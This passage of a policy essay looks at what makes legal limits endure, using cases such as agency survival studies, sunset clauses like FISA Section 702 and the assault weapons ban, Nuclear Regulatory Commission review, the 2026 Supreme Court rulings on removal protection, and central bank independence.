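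The budget result is also weaker than it looks. The 39 agencies outside normal review include Amtrak, the Congressional Budget Office and others that differ from a typical bureau in many ways. Some agencies gained the exemption after they were created, and Lewis could not tell which. An agency has to survive long enough to receive a late exemption, so the exempt group would look durable even if the exemption had no effect. The exemption also did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. Republicans closed it in 1995 after winning control of Congress. Many of them had resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

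### Constitutions

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton applied survival analysis to national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that half last no more than nineteen years. They found that wars, coups and changes of regime raise the risk that a constitution will end, but that three design features are associated with longer life: inclusion, flexibility and specificity. A constitution is inclusive if a wide range of groups helped to make it or has a stake in it, flexible if people can amend it without great difficulty, and specific if it covers many subjects in some detail. The link with specificity may be surprising, because the long-lived American constitution is short. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton reason that groups that have bargained over the details have more invested in the result, and that detail makes a breach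 easier to see.

The benefit of flexibility seems to conflict with Lewis's finding that protection from change helps agencies last. Part of the explanation is that a constitution can last while particular rules in it do not. The Mexican constitution of 1917 is still in force after hundreds of amendments. It originally barred joint-stock companies from owning farmland, but a 1992 amendment let them own it within size limits. A study of constitutions counts Mexico's as a great success, even though people who cared about the farmland rule lost it.

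Easy amendment probably helps a framework survive by letting it adapt. Whether it helps a limit survive depends on whether people want to tighten or loosen that limit. The ozone treaty's members tightened its limits, while the Federal Reserve loosened those in Glass-Steagall.

### Strong coalitions choose strong devices

The main difficulty with all these studies is that devices are not assigned at random. A coalition strong enough to win an independent board with its own budget may also be strong enough to defend the board for thirty years, and the board's survival would then be mistaken for an effect of its design. To address this, Lewis controlled for the kind of work an agency does, its size and the politics at its creation. Regulatory agencies lasted longer whatever their design, with about a 48 percent chance of reaching fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. He also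 wanted to control for how strongly an agency's clients supported it, but had no measure of it.

The bias can also make Lewis's figures understate the effect of insulation. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) starts from the common view that politicians insulate agencies because they fear losing office. If those who fear it most insulate most, insulated agencies will tend to have weak supporters. I doubt that anyone can tell from these data which bias is larger.

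A falling hazard raises a similar problem, because the average can fall even if no limit becomes safer. Suppose that half of all limits have a constant hazard of 10 percent a year and half have a constant hazard of 1 percent. The average hazard is 5.5 percent in the first year, but by the twentieth anniversary most of the weak limits have gone and the average is about 2.2 percent. Lewis tested for hidden differences of this kind among agencies and found no sign of them. Anyone who relies on a limit because it has lasted twenty years should still ask whether it has gained defenders since or was always strong.

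Lifespan figures also don't show whether a law or programme was weakened while it formally survived. Sections 20 and 32 of Glass-Steagall would enter a dataset with a lifespan of 66 years, although the Federal Reserve had been weakening Section 20 for the last twelve. In *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, Haselswerdt (2014) notes that a programme may also run short of money or grow beyond anything its creators planned. Conversely, an agency's closure can count as a death even when it strengthens the policy. The government closed four narcotics agencies to create the Drug Enforcement Administration, and Lewis's data record four deaths. In almost all closures, other agencies took over the work.

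Dangerous technologies offer few cases to study. If ten limits had each held for thirty years, the record would be 300 years without a failure. That would still be compatible with a hazard of 1 percent a year, at which four in ten would fail within fifty years. Comparing devices takes far more data. By a standard formula for survival studies, a researcher needs about 65 endings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a device halves the hazard, even if half of the limits have the device. Lewis had 250 endings. Nuclear, biological and AI limits together have far fewer than 65, and adding treaties, which researchers have studied in the same way, would mix in agreements on trade and fishing.

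### Separating the device from the coalition

A better study would compare limits that had similar coalitions behind them but used different devices. One approach is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Harvey (2019) discusses its use in American political history. A researcher could collect floor votes on whether to add an independent board to a bill, then compare how long the laws lasted where the board won or lost by a vote or two. The coalitions behind the two groups of laws would be nearly the same. However, party leaders count votes before they call them, so the outcomes of close votes may not be due to chance.

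Court rulings may provide better evidence, because they can change a legal protection for many agencies at once, regardless of who supports each one. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which Congress had used to block presidential plans, and the president's power to reorganise agencies by plan then lapsed. Agencies that had been open to such plans gained a protection that others already had. If the protection matters, their risk of closure should have fallen after 1984 by more than that of agencies that were exempt all along. The comparison would rest on little data, since Lewis found only one exempt agency that closed in the whole period, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The 2026 American rulings on insulated agencies may allow a similar test.

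Such a study would also have to record how each limit worked in practice each year. For a regulator, that means its staff, inspections, penalties and the exemptions it granted. Researchers could then treat the year in which enforcement collapsed as the end of the limit, even if the law was never repealed.

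## Do expiry dates protect limits or undo them?

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to renew it, whereas a permanent law stands until its opponents repeal it. In the United States, a repeal and a renewal each normally need the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose that each of the three has an 80 percent chance of favouring a limit, independently of the others. A permanent limit is repealed only if all three oppose it, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. An expiring limit is renewed only if all three favour it, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so it lapses about 49 percent of the time. In practice, chambers and presidents of the same party often agree, which makes the gap smaller, but there is some gap wherever several bodies must consent to a new law.

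This gap helps restraint when the expiring law grants a dangerous power, such as warrantless surveillance, but harms it when the law is itself a limit, such as a weapon ban or an arms treaty like New START.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose that a law runs for terms of T years and that the legislature renews it with probability p at the end of each term. The law is certain to last one term. It lasts a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so its expected life is

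T × (1 + p + p² + …) = T/(1 − p).

A law with five-year terms and an 80 percent chance of renewal each time lasts 5/0.2, or 25 years, on average. A permanent law with a 2 percent chance of repeal each year lasts an average of 1/0.02, or 50 years. A law with five-year terms matches that only if its chance of renewal is 90 percent. Expiry dates compare better if permanent laws are less secure. At a yearly risk of 4.5 percent, close to Patashnik's figure for young programmes that change or end, a permanent law lasts about 22 years, and a law with five-year terms matches it if its chance of renewal is about 78 percent.

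The average also doesn't show how early the losses come. With five-year terms and a 0.8 chance of renewal at each vote, only 41 percent of laws would survive the vote in year 20, compared with 67 percent of permanent laws with the 2 percent annual risk.

When legislators can't agree on a full term, they often pass a short extension instead, much as governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the last smallpox virus. Each extension of an expiring law is another vote that can fail. If each monthly extension has a 95 percent chance of passing, the law lasts only 20 months on average.

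The formula gives every renewal the same probability, p, but in practice p rises after an attack or an accident and falls as people forget it. The formula also leaves out any changes the legislature makes when it renews.

### A power that expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approved the general procedures once a year rather than each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) cited the government's figure that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the programme. The government therefore had a strong reason to keep it.

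Section 702's predecessor, passed in 2007 with a 180-day limit, expired in February 2008, five months before Congress enacted Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress set a new expiry date at every renewal and made most of its changes to the law on those occasions. Some of these changes tightened limits on surveillance and others loosened them. In 2024 Congress barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target and required closer supervision of the FBI's searches. The same act widened the definition of foreign intelligence to cover drug trafficking and let the agencies demand help from more kinds of companies.

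That renewal ran for two years. In April 2026 Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year extension, and Congress settled for ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). It then added 45 days, to 12 June. Members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, while the administration wanted a longer extension without that requirement. A three-year compromise looked possible until President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the agencies then refused to renew the law. The Senate had voted 47–52 against taking up a renewal that the House had passed, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*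 On 11 June the House defeated a further extension by 198 to 218, and the law expired the next day.

The surveillance continued because Congress had written a transition clause that keeps any existing court order in effect until the order expires. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection. The court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, unless it finds another route. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a letter of 6 June in which two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The Bush administration ran a surveillance programme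 outside the statute after 2001, so this could happen again.

The lapse also removed some protection, because an expiry date on a whole statute can end restrictions along with powers. The date covered all of the act's Title VII, including a section that required a court order before agencies could target an American abroad. Before 2008, agencies had needed only the attorney general's approval.

Congress had still not restored Section 702 by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of the law's supporters wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A legislator who opposes warrantless searches may still vote for a defence bill that allows them. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence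 Committee, who wanted the renewal done before a new Congress met in January because afterwards "it's going to be a very different 702". More than two dozen advocacy groups asked leaders to keep the renewal out of any such bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

The expiry date has given critics of Section 702 bargaining power, but so far they have not won a warrant rule. They did better in 2015 with Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and a day later Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. The deadline was only one of the pressures on Congress, because Edward Snowden had exposed the programme in 2013 and an appeals court had ruled it unlawful a few weeks before the deadline.

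### Limits that expired

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic rifles, which it called assault weapons, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had first approved the ban by 216 to 214, and supporters had agreed to let it expire after ten years to help win votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby, which had backed the bill, then opposed it, and the Senate rejected it by 90 to 8. House leaders never allowed a vote on renewal, although President Bush had said he would sign one. The ban expired on 13 September 2004.

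If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have had to get a repeal through the same Senate and past the same president. The expiry date very probably explains why the ban ended when it did, but it is less clear how much protection ended with it. Christopher Koper wrote in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004) that a renewal would likely have small effects at best, perhaps too small to measure. The law had exempted weapons and magazines people already owned, and manufacturers sold slightly altered rifles throughout.

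American chemical-security rules lapsed in 2023 for a different reason. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set standards for plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release, and authorised the programme for three years. Congress then repeatedly extended it, sometimes by only months. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites. Inspectors checked the plants' defences, and the department compared the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list. That July the House voted 409–1 for another extension. Senate leaders tried to pass it without a recorded vote, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether the programme duplicated other rules. The authority ran out on 28 July, and two years later Congress had not restored it.

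The chemical industry's main trade group had asked Congress to keep the rules. Its members had already paid for fences and cameras, and a federal standard spared them from having to meet differing state standards. The rules had gained the kind of defender Patashnik looks for, but they lapsed because the Senate was short of time and one senator objected.

### Do organised beneficiaries decide?

Olson's argument about small groups suggests that legislatures will renew laws with organised beneficiaries and let laws that protect the general public lapse. The Price-Anderson Act fits the first half. In 1957 Congress capped what the operator of a nuclear plant could owe after an accident, and promised public money on top of private insurance. It set the act to expire after ten years because it expected insurers to need help only while the industry was new. Congress extended the act in the mid-1960s,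 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The early extensions ran for ten years, but the latest runs for forty, to 2065, so the expiry date now does little to limit the act.

Cover for new reactors lapsed for most of the period between August 2002 and August 2005. Existing plants kept theirs, and nobody was building a new one, so the lapse put little pressure on anyone. The renewals also benefited the public. Starting in 1975, Congress shifted the cost of a large accident from the Treasury to the plant owners, who must now all contribute if one owner's accident costs more than its insurance covers.

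The second half of the argument is weaker. Since 1988 a federal law has banned guns that metal detectors cannot find. It protects everybody a little and has an expiry date, yet Congress has renewed it each time, most recently in 2024. Few companies wanted to sell such guns, so the gain from dropping the ban was close to zero, in the terms of the worked example, and few lobbyists worked against renewal. The assault-weapons ban, by contrast, affected popular products and faced a powerful lobby.

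A limit can also keep being renewed if the people it protects are organised. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Civil-rights groups defended it, and Congress renewed the original five-year provision in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time for 25 years and by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate. But the 2006 renewal did not bring the re-examination that expiry dates are supposed to force. Congress kept the formula that decided which places the rule covered, which relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down as out of date, and Section 5 stopped having any effect.

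Historians and lobbyists remember these laws because of what happened to them, so a handful of examples cannot settle whether expiry dates protect limits or undo them. They suggest that a motivated opponent who controls the timetable is at least as dangerous to an expiring limit as a lack of organised supporters. Section 702 lapsed even though every intelligence agency backed it.

### Sunset review in the states

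American states have tried expiry dates on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Under laws of this kind, many agencies have scheduled closing dates, and each one closes unless the legislature reviews it and votes to continue it. By 1981, 36 states had adopted one. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, attracted lobbyists, and closed few sizeable agencies.

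Colorado's first round of sunset reviews ended only a few minor boards and cost far more than it saved. One of those boards was the boxing commission, and the state had no regulation of professional boxing from 1977 until the legislature restored it in 2000. Boxers had no lobby comparable to that of the state's doctors or lawyers.

Texas has kept its system, and its record is more substantial. By the early 2020s, its Sunset Advisory Commission counted about forty agencies that the legislature had abolished outright since 1977, and about fifty more that it had merged or whose work it had transferred. The commission has its own staff and often recommends that an agency continue with changes. Those changes are probably more important than the closures.

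Licensing boards give the best evidence that organised beneficiaries keep their protections. Members of a licensed trade gain when a board keeps newcomers out, while each customer pays slightly more. States reviewed these boards repeatedly, yet *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, found only eight cases in forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. Some boards may have survived because they protect the public, though this is more plausible for boards that license surgeons than for those that license barbers.

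Reviews also give leverage to anyone who can delay a vote. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without passing a bill to extend the life of the state Medical Board, which licenses doctors, although nobody had proposed to stop licensing them. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, wanted a special session to revive a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the need to rescue the board helped him get one. The legislature then saved the board, but the bathroom bill failed.

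### Romano and Coffee on financial law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case for expiry dates on financial rules in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argued that legislatures pass major financial laws after crises, when they know least about what went wrong and feel the most pressure to act. They therefore adopt proposals already drafted for other reasons. Mistakes are then hard to repeal, because American legislation can fail at many stages. Romano wanted these laws to expire after a fixed period, so that Congress would have to reconsider them with better information and calmer voters. She also wanted the rules to leave more room for experiment.

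Coffee replied that the industry is strongest in the calm period Romano wanted, because public attention will have faded by the renewal date. The banks would then only have to delay renewal instead of winning a repeal.

An expiry date could have weakened Dodd-Frank. If Congress had passed the act in 2010 with a five-year limit, it would have come up for renewal in July 2015, when Republicans, most of whom had opposed it, controlled both chambers. President Obama's veto threat protected most of the act from repeal, but he could not have vetoed a lapse. Congress might still have renewed much of it, since many Republicans would not have wanted the blame for the next crash, but the banks would have bargained from a far stronger position than they had in 2018.

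Romano could answer that almost everyone thought the $50 billion threshold too low, and that a renewal in 2015 would have raised it three years earlier. Sarbanes-Oxley is a harder case for her, because regulators and Congress eased its costly audit rule for small companies even though the law had no expiry date. Crisis laws are evidently easier to correct than her argument requires, at least when a mistake hurts firms that can lobby. When a mistake leaves depositors exposed, there is no such lobby to press for a correction, and an expiry date does little to create one.

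The choice between them partly depends on which error does more harm. Keeping a needless audit rule for five extra years costs companies money, but if Congress lets a limit on engineered pathogens lapse for five years, the harm may be irreversible. Coffee's position is therefore stronger for the most dangerous technologies than for accounting, provided that the limit does some good.

### What to settle when writing the clause

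Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, wants legislators to use expiry dates in AI law because he worries about rules that outlive their purpose. His example in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* is a rule that truckers must place warning triangles behind a stopped truck, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver. He proposes that the legislature decide in advance how long the trial period lasts, what evidence will count, how large a majority a renewal needs, and whether a renewed law becomes permanent. He concedes that expiry dates have worked less well in practice than in theory. Sponsors may win over sceptics by promising an honest review and then make the law permanent anyway, and firms may not prepare for a law that could soon expire.

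His remedy for weak reviews is clear criteria and outside evaluators, such as the new AI law centres at universities. Without criteria set in advance, a legislature can decide what counted as success after seeing the results. The criteria also need to suit the law's purpose. A rule against a rare disaster may show no benefit in five years even if it is working, while its costs will show up at once. Reviewers of such a rule could measure whether companies follow it and whether inspectors find dangerous practices, instead of counting disasters.

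Outside evaluators help only if they can see inside the companies and the legislature has to respond. Frazier's own figures on regulatory reviews suggest that results depend heavily on the people in charge. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed few of them. A later study of 22 agencies, completed by 2014, found that reviews led them to revise, clarify or remove text 90 percent of the time. Frazier infers that legislators probably often get statutes wrong too. But the 90 percent includes clarifications of wording, and agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change.

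Frazier also proposes sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. He points to California's privacy agency, which quickly missed its deadlines for writing rules. A sunrise clause would spare companies from regulation that the agency isn't ready to enforce. But a government that dislikes the law could also keep it from taking effect by leaving posts unfilled, which would be as easy as shelving Dodd-Frank's rule on bankers' pay.

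The most important choice is probably what happens when nobody acts. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends a declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but he can do that by publishing a notice and telling Congress. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. An expiry date restrains a power much better if someone other than its holder must agree to the renewal, as Congress must for Section 702. The restraint also takes effect sooner if the transition clause is short.

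When a law sets a limit, the legislature can require a review without making the law lapse. Congress came close to this by accident with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets. The commission's formal authorisation ran out in 2013, but Congress continued to fund it and it kept enforcing the law for more than a decade. A legislature could do this deliberately for AI by requiring an evaluation every few years, guaranteeing a vote on the findings in both chambers, and keeping the limit in force until both had voted to change it. Guaranteed votes would probably have saved the chemical-security rules, since almost every member of the House wanted them. However, one chamber could also keep a rule like the one on warning triangles in force by refusing to change it.

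## Can independent reviewers hold out against a government that wants a different answer?

A scheduled review protects a limit only if the reviewer can give an answer that the government dislikes. In 1956 a committee of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission studied plans for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, and reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, withheld the report and issued a construction permit. One of its members told Congress about the report, and in 1957 Congress established the committee by law as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and made its reports on licence applications public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody outside the plant was harmed.

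### What independence consists of

The scientists could speak freely to the commission but could not publish. Independence has several parts, and each protects against a different pressure.

Fixed terms help keep reviewers in office when an election changes the government. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so a new president inherits most of them. But a term does little if the president can fire an official at will. As Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the end of the term is then only the latest date on which the official leaves. Removal protection guards officials against the threat of dismissal over a particular decision, but it helps less near the end of a term if they hope to be reappointed.

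Independent funding protects a reviewer from a government that would weaken it through gradual budget cuts without ever disputing its findings. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, but most federal regulators need Congress to approve their funding each year, even those that collect much of the money in fees from the companies they regulate.

Board members rely on their staff for most of what they know, so it matters who controls the staff. The Federal Reserve lost many of its bank supervisors while its governors kept all their legal protection, because the people who run the board can cut its staff. Legal protection for board members therefore does not protect their inspectors from a new majority on the board.

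The right to publish guards against suppression of the kind that happened in 1956, but others can still ignore the reviewers' findings unless required to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot make rules, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The secretary may refuse to adopt them, but any refusal must be on the record.

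A government that can't influence a reviewer in one way can try another, much as a ban that is hard to repeal tends to gain exemptions. If a reviewer's members have secure tenure but no say over its staff, the government will probably apply pressure through the staff. The US government has put pressure on the review of nuclear power in several ways within two years.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

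In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC has five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, who serve staggered five-year terms. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

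In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump gave no cause. An order in February 2025 had already required independent agencies to send their most important rules to the White House for review. Exemption from that review was one of the protections Lewis had found in long-lived agencies.

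Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, went much further into the commission's work. It called for decisions on new reactors within eighteen months and on extending old reactors' lives within twelve. The commission's fees to applicants are capped, so a late decision costs it money, but the reactor is not approved by default. The order also told the commission to rewrite its rules by late November 2026, reorganise its staff, and reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. The commission can still take extra time, and it recently extended its review of a uranium-enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027.

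On the same day, Trump signed another order under which the Department of Energy would authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence. The 1974 split separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it, and the department inherited the promotional role, so the order combines the two roles again for those reactors.

On 17 November 2026, the commission published a rule limiting the safety committee to the reviews required by statute and to safety issues that are new or especially important, The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The order had called for the committee to be reduced to its legal minimum. The commission no longer has to send the committee applications to renew a reactor's licence. The committee also loses its three-yearly reviews of the agency's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Its reviews do not cover physical security or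 emergency planning outside the plant. The commission can still ask it to study particular issues.

Most of what the committee loses came from the commission's own regulations. Most of what it keeps comes from the 1957 law, so the commission can weaken it only so far without Congress. But a bill that would write the order's instruction into statute has passed the House and is waiting in the Senate.

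The rule sets a minimum of seven members for the committee, which now has nine. The commission expects the rule to save less than $400,000 a year, which is tiny beside a budget of roughly $1 billion. Its better argument is that scarce experts should work on new designs. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the rule. But a reviewer that has no right to a response, and doesn't regularly review the agency's research, is less likely to find a problem that nobody asked about. The commission also appoints the committee's members, so the right to publish has always been the strongest part of the committee's independence.

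The commission called the change uncontroversial and used a fast procedure. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December 2026. If they do, the commission would normally withdraw the rule and continue with a slower companion proposal.

### Did the commission block useful reactors?

The reformers point to the licensing record. According to Executive Order 14300, the United States approved 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of those it has approved since, only two have entered commercial operation. Applicants pay for the reviewers' time by the hour. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said it had spent about $500 million preparing one design for review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify it.

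A reviewer who is held responsible only for accidents also has little reason to count the coal smoke that a reactor would have prevented. In the worked example, the reviewer weighs the harm of 10 carefully and ignores the benefit of 6. Many Democrats shared this complaint. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law that, among other things, required the commission to change its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear power.

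The record is less damaging to the commission than it looks. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed fourteen large reactors. Utilities finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than twice the original estimate. They abandoned another two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never built the other ten. For large reactors, then, the obstacle was the cost of construction, not a lack of licences. Reformers can reply that strict rules also raise construction costs. Their case is stronger for small new designs, because the company must pay for the review before it has anything to sell.

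Critics fear that a regulator under orders to hurry will miss something. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the orders of May 2025 made a serious accident almost certain eventually. The usual example is Japan, whose nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan set up a separate regulator. The accident also led to the shutdown of Japan's other reactors, so an industry can lose a great deal from weak supervision. Lyman's forecast is hard to check, because serious accidents are so rare that even a worse regulator could go decades without one.

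The reformers mainly object to the priorities Congress set for the commission. Congress could change those without changing the commissioners' tenure, as it did in 2024. Firing a commissioner changes who decides and gives the remaining ones a reason to consider the president's wishes in every later case, including those where the reformers would want a refusal.

### The rulings of June 2026

Trump had already fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for the same three causes that applied to nuclear commissioners, a limit the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

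In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who has to act through subordinates. If the president cannot remove them, Roberts argued, he cannot answer for what they do, and voters cannot tell whom to blame. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that an agency that writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies is executing the law.

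Slaughter argued that Congress relied on the 1935 ruling when it built agencies outside the president's control. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem". He added that officials shielded from the president often become more obedient to Congress. This fits Lewis's guess that insulated agencies last by staying close to what Congress wants.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She expected chaos in the lower courts.

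The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The NRC's commissioners are almost certainly among them, since the NRC issues binding rules and licences. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new rule as covering every principal officer. Whether lower officials and civil servants keep their protection is unsettled. Lawfare found language in the opinion that could be read to include them, and *A President Unbound* lists the civil service among the questions Roberts left open. If they lose their protection too, a president could remove the analysts as well as the commissioners.

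In such cases, the Court has generally struck out the protection and left the agency's powers in place. The FTC still administers about 80 statutes, but now under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted so much power to an agency the president controls. Gorsuch added that taking that power back would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

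### Why the Court spared the Federal Reserve

On the same day, by five votes to four, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025 Pulte, the housing regulator, had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Trump called for her resignation on social media and fired her days later. The government did not dispute that governors are protected from removal. But it argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct would justify removal, and that no court could keep her in office during the case. The Court rejected all three arguments because together they would have made the protection meaningless.

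It did not decide whether Trump had good cause. Cook was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and Trump had given her none of these. He may try again to remove her once she has had a chance to respond. Whether the cause suffices would then depend on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to her duties.

Roberts justified the exception by history. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it realised, he said, that it would have to "tie its own hands". It gave the job of issuing money to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Congress later chartered two similar banks, the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. The president could appoint only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts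 argued that the founders accepted that politicians should not control the money supply, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

Both banks lost their charters after twenty years, so they are an awkward model of lasting restraint. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank in 1832 and won re-election. The banks also don't closely match the Federal Reserve, because the president nominates all seven of its governors. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* said Roberts gave little reasoning for the exception, while Lawfare called its historical grounds shaky and its practical grounds strong. The dissenters in the Slaughter case asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

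The exception is useful for now, and Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argued that it helps Kevin Warsh, the new chair, resist Trump's demands for lower interest rates. But the Court warned that it was not approving any new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that had little to do with monetary policy, so Congress probably cannot protect a technology regulator by placing it inside the Fed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, asked whether even the Fed's existing regulatory powers were all closely enough connected to monetary policy, and the bank capital rules may one day depend on the answer.

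### What an American designer can still use

The Court said that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its work, and it distinguished powers to investigate and inform from powers to enforce. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, has a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot remove him. A reviewer of dangerous technologies on this model could probably inspect, report and testify if someone else made the decisions. Congress could still close it, as it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

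For agencies that do enforce the law, the Congressional Research Service suggests procedural hurdles, such as requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority. The effect of a quorum rule depends on what the law allows while the agency lacks one. If building a reactor requires a licence, the limit holds because the agency cannot issue any, but if companies may do as they like until the agency orders them to stop, nothing restrains them. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

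Supermajority rules have a similar weakness. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes forces the majority to win over at least one other member. But a president can now fire the minority members. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the commission then can't act. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can do whatever they all agree on. A designer who wants to make approvals difficult should therefore base the threshold on all seats, including empty ones.

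The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, although this helps little when the president's party controls it. Courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency skipped required steps or didn't give adequate reasons, and the president cannot fire federal judges.

### Central banks and inflation

Central banks provide the best evidence on whether independence changes decisions, because many countries have made theirs independent and inflation is easy to measure. The argument for independence follows from Kydland and Prescott's account of inflation. A government tempted to surprise people with higher prices does better to give control of interest rates to officials who are less tempted.

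Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), scored sixteen rich countries on the legal independence of their central banks and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation. New Zealand and Spain, with the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so lower inflation did not appear to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

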